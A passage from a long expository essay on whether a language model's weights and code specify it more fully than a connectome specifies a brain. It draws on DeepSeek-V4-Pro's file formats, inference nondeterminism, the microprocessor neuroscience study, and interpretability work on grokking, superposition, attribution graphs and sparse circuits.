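Now suppose the weights stay the same but the code makes B output 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise. B's input is still 0.5, so B outputs 1, and C receives 1.0 − 1.0 = 0. The gradient changes too, because slightly raising or lowering the weight from A to B no longer changes B's output.

Someone with only the three weights couldn't tell whether C's output should be 0.5 or 0. Weights without code therefore don't fully determine a network's behaviour, and neither do synapse counts alone.

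Even reading the values of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights requires code. Most of the weights belong to the experts, and each of these is stored in four bits. A table in the conversion script gives the number that each of the 16 possible four-bit patterns represents, from −6 to 6. The code then multiplies that number by a scale that 32 weights share. The files label each pair of these weights as a single eight-bit integer, so a program that relied on the label might read a byte as −43 when it actually contains two weights, 3 and −3, before scaling.

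The documentation of vLLM, a program for running language models, describes a possible mistake of this kind. Some models in the DeepSeek-V4 family store their experts' weights in four bits and others in eight, and the configuration file specifies the format. If vLLM looked up this setting too early, it would always default to four bits and mishandle the eight-bit models without reporting an error.

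The order of the numbers also matters. The model encodes each token's position by rotating pairs of numbers, so the code has to specify which numbers form a pair. When programmers added the model to the software library Transformers, they reused code from the previous version, DeepSeek-V3. According to a record of their changes on SemanticDiff, this code left the numbers in a different order from the one V4 had in training. The programmers had to restore the original order so that the next matrix would multiply the right numbers.

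The information missing from a weights file is much easier to supply than the information missing from a connectome. It consists of a few thousand lines of existing code, and the same code applies to every weight. Programmers who rewrite the code can check their version by running it and the original on the same input and comparing the results. A neuroscientist who writes an equation for a neuron has only the animal to compare it with, and different neurons may need different equations.

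### The missing terms one by one

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing Weights* that a connectome shows only which weights are not zero. They suggest that neuroscientists might greatly value knowing the signs and sizes of those weights, which AI researchers already have for artificial networks. This slightly understates what connectomes show, because synapse counts are a fair guide to connection strength in some animals. But researchers don't have to estimate an artificial network's weights from something else.

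| Missing from a connectome | Counterpart in DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and strength | The value of the weight | Weights |
| Threshold and resting voltage | Biases, though most weight matrices have none | Weights |
| How output grows with input | Activation function | Code and configuration |
| Time constant | None: the network computes in discrete steps | Code gives the order |
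| Gap-junction conductance | None | – |
| Neuromodulator state | Numbers computed from the preceding text | Weights, code and text |

"None" in this table means there is nothing to measure. The network has no gap junctions, so a file that leaves them out is still complete. Leaving them out of a worm's wiring diagram would be an error, because worms do have gap junctions.

The activation function is the artificial version of $f$ in the neuron equation. The configuration file gives its name, SiLU, and the formula is $x/(1+e^{-x})$. An input of 2 gives 1.76, and an input of −2 gives −0.24. Someone would have to record from a biological neuron to find its equivalent curve.

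The last row is the most interesting because language models, like the crab's stomach circuit, respond differently to the same input at different times. The word "bank" affects a model differently after a sentence about rivers than after one about loans. The weights are the same in both cases, but the attention layers have stored different numbers for the earlier tokens. Attention is the closest parallel to a synapse that a neuromodulator can strengthen or weaken, because how much one token contributes to another depends on the content of both.

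An experimenter has to measure a crab's modulator state, but a language model's state follows from the text, the weights and the code. Anyone with all three can recompute it and restart the model from exactly the same state as many times as they like, which is impossible with an animal.

This requires the exact text that the network received, which may differ from what the user saw. DeepSeek-V4-Pro can write out its reasoning before it answers. By default, the encoding script deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, but it keeps all the reasoning if the model has access to tools such as a search engine. A researcher who reconstructed the text incorrectly would be studying the model in the wrong state.

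### What the files still leave open

The network's final output is a list of scores, and the files don't force the user to turn these into text in any particular way. The usual method is to give each token $k$ with score $s_k$ a probability of

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

and draw one at random. $T$ is the temperature, and lower values favour the tokens with the highest scores. Suppose there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the first 73 per cent of the time. At 0.6, it does so 84 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's own release contains both values, since its instructions recommend 1 but the generation script uses 0.6 unless the user changes it.

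For the random draw, the script sets a seed, the number from which the computer generates its random numbers, to 33377335. A user who keeps the same seed and settings gets the same random numbers each time.

Instructions added to the conversation can matter far more than temperature. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has three reasoning modes that use the same weights. The encoding script selects one by changing the markers and, for the highest setting, adding a paragraph of instructions to use maximum effort. In DeepSeek's own tests, included in the Hugging Face copy, the model solved 31.7 per cent of the problems from a February 2026 mathematics competition without reasoning, 94.0 per cent with it and 95.2 per cent at the highest setting.

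Tools also raised the model's score on HLE, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, from 37.7 to 48.2 per cent. The results of a web search depend on what is on the web that day, which nobody can work out from the weights.

The instructions and search results are part of the input, so they don't make the weights and code an incomplete specification. But predicting how a company's product will behave also requires knowing what the company adds to the user's message, which the weights and code don't contain.

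### Different answers at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the script always chooses the token with the highest score. The same text should then always produce the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described a test with Qwen3-235B, another model with public weights. The researchers ran the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, for 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times.

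All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where the model gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in eight.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, the exact result is 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. Adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4 = 8, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

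The programs that run language models avoid operations whose order depends on timing. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical to the last digit. The lab argues against the common explanation that a language model's output varies between runs because graphics processors do many additions at once and combine the results in the order they finish.

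The order of the additions changes with the number of requests the computer is handling. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. With a large batch, each part of the processor can add up a whole row of numbers by itself. With a small batch, this would leave some parts idle, so the software splits each row into pieces, adds up each piece separately and combines the totals. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the result looks random to them.

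*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that such tiny differences usually have no effect because the token with the highest score nearly always stays the highest. But if two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can swap their order, and the rest of the text may then change because each new token depends on the ones before it. *LLM-42* (2026) adds that small errors can build up across layers and from one token to the next.

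A random seed doesn't solve this problem because it controls the random draw but not the rounding (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examines token probabilities instead of the finished text and treats the rounding as a shift in those probabilities, which could affect results at any temperature, not just zero.

The fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. When computing attention, the usual software might split 1,000 stored entries into four pieces of 250 to spread the work over four parts of the processor, and into a different number of pieces at other times. The corrected version always uses pieces of 256, so it makes three full pieces and one of 232. With this and similar changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

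The fix makes the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab found that 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the fix, or about 62 per cent longer. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives this figure as the loss in throughput, but throughput, the number of requests per second, fell by 38 per cent. It also reports that the team behind SGLang, another program for running language models, later reduced the overhead to about 34 per cent.

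Others have looked for solutions that take less computation. *LLM-42* proposes generating text quickly, checking it with additions done in a fixed order, and redoing any tokens that fail the check. Only requests that need reproducible answers would then require the extra work. DeepSeek has built routines for V4 whose results don't depend on batch size, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes them as intended to make training and use exactly reproducible.

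*DiFR* (2025) notes that the fix works only if the model, the software and the type of processor all stay the same. Two companies that run the same weights on different hardware may get different answers. In mixture-of-experts models, other requests in the batch can cause a larger change than rounding does. If each expert can take only a limited number of tokens, a token's assignment to an expert can depend on what other users have sent. To reproduce an answer from such a system, one would need to know the rest of the batch or change how the system assigns tokens.

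### How much each record leaves undetermined

These rounding differences and the gaps in a connectome can't be measured on a common scale, but the examples suggest that the rounding differences are much smaller. The same synapse counts allowed outputs from 0 to 1.5 in the three-neuron circuit, and opposite motion preferences for the same cell type in the fly vision models. In the Feynman test, the first 102 tokens were identical in every run. The runs first differed in whether they gave his birthplace as Queens or New York City, which includes Queens.

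Changing the precision of the weights themselves can also have a fairly modest effect. The chip company AMD converted most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's experts to a different four-bit format. According to AMD's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-NVFP4*, the converted model scored 94.77 per cent on a test of school mathematics, and the original scored 95.38. This is the company's own result on a single test, and similar scores don't mean the two models gave the same answers.

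Thinking Machines Lab counted how many answers differed, not how many made different claims. Differences between runs could matter more when a model is writing a program or controlling other software, because one changed token might lead it to a different file or command. A long task also has more near-ties than a short answer. It may therefore be impossible to predict a particular run word for word without knowing the batch, even though the scores for the next token are easy to predict.

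The two kinds of gap also differ in what it takes to fill them. Anyone who runs the model can choose an order of additions and accept the slower speed, but estimating the strength of a synapse in a dead animal takes new experiments on other animals.

### Who has the files

All of this assumes white-box access, the ability to read and change everything inside a model. Outside researchers have this access to DeepSeek-V4-Pro but not to the closed models DeepSeek compared it with, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the leading models are closed. Outsiders can send them text and read the replies, but without the weights, or even the equivalent of a wiring diagram, they can't calculate gradients or silence one part of the network.

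Researchers can study an open model instead, but it may be somewhat less capable. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that the model's reasoning trailed the best closed models by about three to six months. Findings from an open model may apply to a closed one with a similar design, but outsiders can't check this by looking inside the closed model. So when people argue that AI is easier to make safe because we can access the weights, "we" mainly means the companies that train the leading models and anyone they give access to.

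## Attempts to explain systems whose every component is known

A company with a model's weights and code can calculate what the model will do with any text but may still be unable to explain why. To see how much complete data helps with explanation, Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a computer chip that engineers already understood (*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, 2017).

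### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

The MOS 6502 chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Engineers photographed it under a microscope, found 3,510 transistors and traced the connections between them. A transistor is an electrical switch, and engineers know exactly how it responds to its inputs. The wiring was therefore enough to build a simulator that shows the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire while the chip runs a game.

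Jonas and Kording also knew what a good explanation of the chip looks like, because engineering students learn it. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores inside the chip). The circuit that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

The experiments in "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" started by disabling one transistor at a time, forcing it to stay on, and checking whether each of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) could still draw its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. Disabling any of the rest had no effect.

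No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game, so it would be misleading to call some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Suppose a broken transistor stops an adder from carrying a 1 from the lowest binary digit to the next. The chip still calculates 1 + 2 correctly, because 01 + 10 = 11 needs no carry, but it calculates 1 + 3 as 2. Donkey Kong will be the only game that fails if it is the only one that needs this carry before its first frame.

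The other analyses found real patterns that were just as easy to misread:

| Analysis | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Compare activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness | The examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
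| Correlate pairs among 64 transistors | Most pairs looked almost independent | Treating them as independent failed badly for the whole group |
| Average the activity in each region | Each region had its own rhythms | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some true influences, such as registers on the accumulator, which holds results | In one game, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
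| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its read–write signal | This revealed little about how the chip processes information |

Many of these results looked like results from real brains. For instance, activity averaged over regions of the chip had a similar mix of fast and slow rhythms, although the chip works completely differently.

Despite these failures, it might still be possible to work out how the chip functions. Jonas and Kording recorded only the start of each game, which involves many computations at once, and they say that removing transistors would have been far more informative if they had also controlled the code. In the carry example, a researcher who made the chip only add would soon notice that it fails whenever both numbers are odd. If the researchers had known that processors contain adders, they could also have searched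 for one. Jonas and Kording also suggest analyses that look for a hierarchy of parts or compare several processors.

The laser experiments on the worm's response to touch support this reply to some extent. They succeeded partly because a touch is simple and easy to repeat. They showed that the worm needs the neuron PVC to respond, but not what PVC computes.

The chip was an easy case in one respect, because engineers had designed it in modules, so a hierarchical explanation was certain to exist. Nobody designs the circuits inside a trained neural network, and they may have no equally tidy explanation.

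### An algorithm in the weights

Researchers have found a clear explanation for at least one small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to do addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2.

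The network treats numbers as angles. Its weights turn each input $a$ into a point on a circle,

$$a \mapsto (\cos\omega_k a,\ \sin\omega_k a), \qquad \omega_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

where the whole number $k$, the frequency, is how many times the points go round the circle as $a$ runs through all 113 values. The network then combines the points for $a$ and $b$ using the identities

$$\cos\omega_k(a+b) = \cos\omega_k a\cos\omega_k b - \sin\omega_k a\sin\omega_k b$$
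$$\sin\omega_k(a+b) = \sin\omega_k a\cos\omega_k b + \cos\omega_k a\sin\omega_k b$$

which give the point for the sum. The sum wraps round automatically, because a full turn brings a point back to where it started. Finally, the network scores each possible answer $c$ with something close to

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\omega_k(a+b-c)$$

Every cosine in this sum equals 1 when $c$ is correct.

The network uses several frequencies because one would barely separate the right answer from its neighbours. On a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, each hour is 30 degrees. The inputs 9 and 5 are at 270 and 150 degrees, which add up to 420, the same angle as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. But 3 o'clock is only 30 degrees away, so it scores 0.87. With $k = 5$, each hour is 150 degrees, and 3 o'clock scores −0.87.

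| Answer | Score for $k=1$ | Score for $k=5$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

With both frequencies, no wrong answer gets more than half the score of the right one. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied used three to eight frequencies.

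Nanda and colleagues checked the algorithm by looking for the waves in the weights and following the calculation through the network's activity. They also wrote that activity as a sum of waves, removed chosen frequencies and ran the network again. If the account is right, removing the frequencies the network uses should ruin its answers, while removing others should do little harm. The results confirmed the algorithm. A neuroscientist would find it very hard to do the same in an animal, because it means removing one precise pattern from the activity of many neurons at once.

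During training, the network first memorised its examples and failed on new ones, then quite suddenly began to get new ones right. Researchers call this grokking. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which waves to look for, they could track them throughout training. They found that the circuit had grown gradually, which testing the network's answers alone would not have shown. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the circuit's components appeared before the sharp improvement on new examples.

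It probably helped that modular addition is a simple task with well-understood mathematics, much as knowing about adders would help in studying a processor. The result doesn't necessarily apply to other networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* describes earlier work in which different training settings produced different circuits for the same task. Three years after the original result, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still investigated exactly how a two-layer network uses these waves and why training produces them.

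Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, say that mechanistic interpretability also has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and propose studying when two models share an interpretation.

### Why a neuron is often the wrong unit

In a language model, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of each neuron's connections is hard to interpret. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across many neurons. Researchers call these concepts features.

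A network with two neurons and three features shows how this works:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1 | 0 |
| Feature B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Feature C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither neuron stands for one feature. To find out how strongly feature A is present, the next layer multiplies the neurons' activity by A's pattern and adds up the results. It does the same for B and C, then replaces negative values with zero. The effective weights between the features are

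$$U = W^{\top}W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

where each column of $W$ contains one feature's pattern. If only A is active, at 1, the sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the outputs are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If A and B are both active at 1, they come out at 0.5 each, because each suppresses the other. This rarely matters if A and B rarely occur together, and in return the network can represent three features with two neurons.

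The weight of −0.5 between A and B changes the output whenever both are active, but it exists only because three patterns don't fit into two neurons without overlapping. It doesn't mean that the network has learned that A is evidence against B. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and suggest that they may be the main obstacle to explaining a model as a whole.

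Olah and colleagues trained two toy networks, from different random starts, to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so a researcher couldn't separate them by discarding the small ones. Olah and colleagues describe the note as very preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

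Stronger evidence came from Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights on English text and computer code, then calculated the roughly 331 million effective weights connecting its tokens, positions and features to the scores for the next token.

In one example, the model has to finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE, whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". The largest direct weight from "IN" leads to "utions" instead of "E", even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight therefore makes the model's predictions worse whenever it has any effect. In practice it has little effect, because other parts of the model counteract it.

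Turner and colleagues measured how much each weight changes the model's predictions and ranked the weights from "IN" by this effect. "E" rose to second place and "utions" dropped far down the list. They also estimated whether a weight helps by removing it and checking whether predictions get worse. Useful and harmful weights were found across the whole range of sizes, so size alone was a poor guide to whether a weight helps.

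A weight can also be misread when another input cancels its effect. One feature responds to line breaks and hardly at all to a token's position in the text, even though its largest positive inputs come from position, because input through the attention layer cancels nearly all the variation with position. Two routes cancelled in the same way in the worm-like circuit with neurons A to D, so D didn't respond to A despite a direct connection. The more useful weights into the line-break feature are the negative ones from spaces, which stop it from responding to spaces as it does to line breaks.

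Turner and colleagues found that removing the 70 per cent of weights with the least effect raised the model's prediction error by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a total error of about 3.3. Roughly 100 million weights remained. In a random sample, nearly half the weights helped on average, though many only slightly. They conclude that removing interference isn't enough and that researchers also need a better set of features.

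Applying their test to every weight in a large model would take an enormous amount of computation. Anthropic, the AI company where they work, already trains tools with tens of millions of features, and even 10 million features form 100 trillion ordered pairs.

### Explaining one prompt at a time

Anthropic's researchers designed attribution graphs largely to avoid interference weights. An attribution graph explains how a model reached its answer to a single prompt, so it can leave out every connection from a feature that is inactive on that prompt.

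In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), researchers train a second network to imitate parts of an 18-layer language model using features that are easier to interpret. They run this replacement on a prompt and record which features become active. Roughly, feature $s$ contributes $a_s w_{st}$ to feature $t$, where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{st}$ is the weight from $s$ to $t$. If the activity is zero, so is the contribution, however large the weight. The researchers then draw the contributions that matter most as a graph.

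Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A graph might lead from a feature for Dallas through one for Texas to the answer, Austin. A researcher could test this by suppressing the Texas feature in the original model and checking whether the answer changes. This test matters because the graph is based on a replacement model that only approximates the original, so it may partly describe the replacement's computation rather than the original's.

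Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though the examples they published were mostly successes. The early graphs took attention patterns as given, so they could show that information had moved from one word to another, but not why the model had attended to the first. The researchers acknowledged from the start that this made the graphs useless for many prompts, and they later extended the method to cover attention patterns.

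Outside researchers can make these graphs too, because Anthropic has released tools for several models with public weights. But a graph covers only one prompt. A graph of a correct answer about Dallas doesn't show whether the model would use the same route for Chicago, or whether different wording would activate features that interfere. To predict that, a researcher would have to make more graphs or find an explanation of the weights that holds for every prompt.

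### Training a network to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained new models with far fewer connections rather than trying to interpret an existing model. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron had only a few connections, which made it harder for the network to spread a concept across many neurons.

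The OpenAI team trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task while everything outside the circuit was held at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error.

One task was to close quoted text with the matching mark, single or double. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another neuron's activation is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark.

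Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, a simple list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1, so the model closes it with one bracket. A list inside another list, with two opening brackets in 10 tokens, gives 0.2, so the model uses two. But if a longer inner list brings the text to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the model wrongly uses one.

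Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause errors in the model, and they did. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. The successful prediction is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because the researchers hadn't yet seen the failure when they predicted it. Removing the circuits while leaving the rest of the network intact also badly damaged performance on the tasks.

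The method has serious limits. Gao and colleagues chose three of the simplest-looking circuits to study by hand, and each took about a day. The quotation circuit's main components have 41 connections, but this task uses only nine, so the explanation doesn't cover everything those components do. Turner and colleagues report that Drori repeated the approach and found that a small, readable circuit can misrepresent how the model does the task. Holding the rest of the network at its average also changes the conditions in which the circuit normally works.

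*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this isn't true of ordinary models. Even so, a weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones. They have instead begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with extra layers that translate between the two, hoping to use the sparse model to explain the ordinary one. The results are preliminary.

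### Connectome statistics for a language model

In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (2026), Deng and Jin applied methods from connectomics to two small versions of Google's Gemma 3. They extracted 16,384 features from each layer and recorded which were active together over a million tokens of text. They treated features as nodes and joint activity as connections, and calculated the same statistics that neuroscientists use for brain networks.

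Both models had four properties found in the cortex, at similar values. These included distinct communities of features, a few highly connected hubs, and a "small-world" structure, which combines tight local clusters with short routes across the network. The hubs and communities also had recognisable meanings, related to grammar and word forms, for example. Deng and Jin suggest that learning to predict text pushes a model towards a cortex-like organisation.

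The word "connectome" is slightly misleading here, because the connections are correlations, not weights. Like correlations in the worm's spontaneous activity, they are hard to interpret, since two features might be active together only because both respond to the same phrase. The study can therefore show which features tend to occur together, but not which ones activate others or how the model calculates an answer.

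How much a shared statistic means also depends on the comparison. A common measure of small-world structure is

$$\sigma = \frac{C/C_{\text{rand}}}{L/L_{\text{rand}}}$$

where $C$ measures how tightly nodes cluster, $L$ is the average number of steps between nodes, and the other two values come from a randomised network. Suppose that $C$ is 0.30 and the path lengths are equal. If the randomised network has a clustering of 0.03, $\sigma$ is 10, which looks impressive. But if it keeps each node's number of connections and has a clustering of 0.25, $\sigma$ is only 1.2.

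The position paper *A Path Already Walked* (2026) argues that such claims about language models mostly reflect choices like this unless researchers specify the nodes, connections, prompts, randomised comparison and the behaviour that the statistic should predict. It recommends testing whether the statistic predicts behaviour better than a count of components does.

The microprocessor is another reason for caution. Jonas and Kording found brain-like statistics in its activity too, but learned almost nothing from them about how it worked. A similarity between Gemma and the cortex could likewise be real without explaining how either works.

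Joint activity can still help researchers decide what to test. Deng, Hu and colleagues used it in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* to find groups of features for concepts, such as countries, and for relations, such as "capital city". Removing a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and strengthening one made the model answer as if the question had been different. Combining a relation group with a concept group changed both parts of the answer. These experiments show, as the correlations alone could not, that the groups affect the model's answers, at least for simple questions about concepts and relations.

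## Whether having the weights is like having a complete connectome

Deng and Jin used "connectome" for correlations inside a language model, but AI researchers more often compare connectomes with weights. Chris Olah, who studies the insides of artificial networks, made this comparison in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a note on why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's: "Not only do you have the connectome, you have the weights!" He could look up the connection signs and strengths that even a complete wiring diagram leaves out.

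His other advantages concern experiments. He could record every neuron's response to millions of images without noise and go back to the same neurons later, whereas a neuroscientist loses access to a neuron when the animal dies, if not before. He could also start with an image of random noise and adjust it until it strongly activated a chosen neuron. If the result is a whole dog's head, the neuron detects heads, and if it is only an ear, the neuron probably detects ears. Researchers in different places can also study the same network. Olah and his collaborators all know, for example, that a particular neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 detects cars.

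Olah concluded that researchers have, in principle, everything they need to understand an artificial network, though he admitted that doing so is tricky. *Visualizing Weights*, which he helped write, explains some of the difficulty by comparing weights to a compiled program, which contains every instruction the processor will carry out but none of the names programmers gave to the variables. A large weight between two neurons means little until someone finds out what both neurons respond to. The weights into InceptionV1's car neuron made sense once researchers could see that the neuron responds to windows above wheels.

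It is also hard to summarise connections that run through several layers. Researchers can multiply the weights along each route and add up the results, but this ignores the activation functions. Suppose that $p$ and $q$ are the amounts of fine detail on the left and right of a point in an image. One neuron responds when $p$ is larger and another when $q$ is larger, and a boundary detector adds their outputs:

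$$\max(0,\,p-q) + \max(0,\,q-p) = |p-q|$$

The weights from $p$ are +1 through one neuron and −1 through the other, so the summary gives a total of 0 and suggests that $p$ has no effect. But if $q$ is 1, raising $p$ from 3 to 4 raises the output from 2 to 3. *Visualizing Weights* found this kind of cancellation in InceptionV1's boundary detectors, where the obvious way of summarising the weights gave the wrong answer even though all the weights were available.

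If a connectome shows only which weights are not zero, the equivalent record of an artificial network would be almost useless. Nearly all the weights in an ordinary model are nonzero unless someone has pruned or rounded them, so a list of its connections would look much the same before and after training. Nearly everything the network has learned is in the sizes and signs of its weights. Much of a brain's organisation, by contrast, is in its pattern of connections. The fly's brain has very few of the possible connections, so knowing which ones exist is very informative.

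### Whether the weights are closer to a full specification

One could claim that a model's weights and code are strictly closer to a full specification of the model than a connectome is to a full specification of a brain. The argument has three premises:

1. A record is closer to a full specification if fewer input-output behaviours are compatible with it.
2. A model's weights and code are compatible with exactly one behaviour.
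3. A connectome, even combined with the best available equation for neurons, is compatible with many.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. The premise about connectomes has the best experimental support. Models with the same fly wiring predicted opposite motion preferences for the same cell type, and the crab's stomach circuit changes its rhythm without changing its connections. Two behaviours compatible with the same wiring are enough for the argument, even though nobody can count them all.

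The premise about weights holds only if the code is included, as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and only for the next-token scores (apart from rounding), not for the text a user sees. It also assumes that the weights stay fixed while the model is running. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and former physicist, points out in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that brains don't work this way. A person who thinks about a hard question for ten minutes ends up with a slightly different brain, and the changes from the first five minutes help with the next five. If an AI system learned like this, a copy of its weights would soon be out of date, and a full specification would have to include the learning rule and everything the system had experienced since the copy was made.

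For current language models, though, the premise is close enough to true. The behaviours of a worm and a language model are too different to count on one scale, but the comparison doesn't need one. A record compatible with only one behaviour is as complete as possible, so a record compatible with several is less complete.

The word "strictly" makes most sense when both records describe the same system. Suppose that someone deletes the values from a weights file and keeps only the list of connections. If $B(R)$ is the set of behaviours compatible with record $R$, then

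$$B(\text{weights and code}) \subset B(\text{connections and code})$$

because anyone can work out the connections from the weights, but not the weights from the connections. The same relation would hold between a brain's connectome alone and the connectome together with measurements of everything it leaves out. In this respect, having the weights and code is like having those measurements as well as the connectome.

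The definition in the opening premise is disputable. One could instead call one record closer to a full specification than another only if it contains every kind of information the other contains. The claim fails under that definition, because connectomes contain some kinds of information that weights files lack.

### What a connectome has and a weights file lacks

A connectome built from electron microscope images comes with the shape and position of each neuron. Researchers use these to sort neurons into types and to see which parts of the brain they connect. In an artificial layer, the neurons usually all follow the same formula and have no position beyond their place in a list. Even that place is arbitrary. Leaving out biases, a small network computes $W_2\,f(W_1x)$. If a matrix $P$ puts the neurons in a different order, and both sets of weights change to match, then

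$$W_2P^{\top} f(PW_1x) = W_2P^{\top}P\,f(W_1x) = W_2\,f(W_1x)$$

A layer of ten neurons therefore has 3,628,800 orderings that all give the same behaviour. The order doesn't help to explain anything, whereas a neuron's position in a brain often does. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* points out that brain regions are fairly consistently specialised, so a neuron's region gives a rough idea of what it might be doing. The post also suggests that a biological neuron may be able to represent a more complex concept than an artificial one, because it is a more sophisticated device. If so, brains would have less need to spread concepts across many cells. This is speculative, but a brain could be easier to interpret in some respects even though our records of it are less complete.

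The two kinds of record also divide up design and learning differently:

| | Brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of unit and overall layout | Visible in the connectome | Code |
| Learned values | Mostly unmeasured | Weights |
| Learning rule | Unknown in detail | Training code |
| What learning rewards | Partly innate circuits | Training code and data |

Adam Marblestone bases his case for connectomes on this difference. He is a neuroscientist who runs Convergent Research, an organisation that supports brain mapping. In the interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel asked him why a perfect map of the brain would explain how it works, when people can see every weight in a language model and still can't explain why it is intelligent.

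Marblestone replied that people do have a useful description of a language model, which consists of its architecture, learning rule, starting values and training data. Patel objected that they know these things because they built the model, not because they studied its weights. Marblestone accepted the distinction and said that neuroscientists should aim for the same kind of description of the brain. He doesn't expect them to work out how the brain computes the idea of the Golden Gate Bridge. He drew on an argument by Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, who co-wrote the microprocessor study. They argue that a network that has learned to predict something extremely complex, such as stock prices, may do calculations too complicated for anyone to explain, but people can still easily describe how it was built and what it learned from.

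On this view, a connectome is valuable mainly for information that AI developers already have in their code. Nobody has the brain's code, so researchers must infer its design from the tissue. Marblestone thinks of a connectome as a huge number of constraints on theories about that design. For example, it could show whether the front of the cortex connects to the hearing areas the same way it connects to the visual areas. If so, that would be some evidence that the cortex uses one learning method for both. Experimenters could investigate such questions one at a time, but a map would answer many of them at once.

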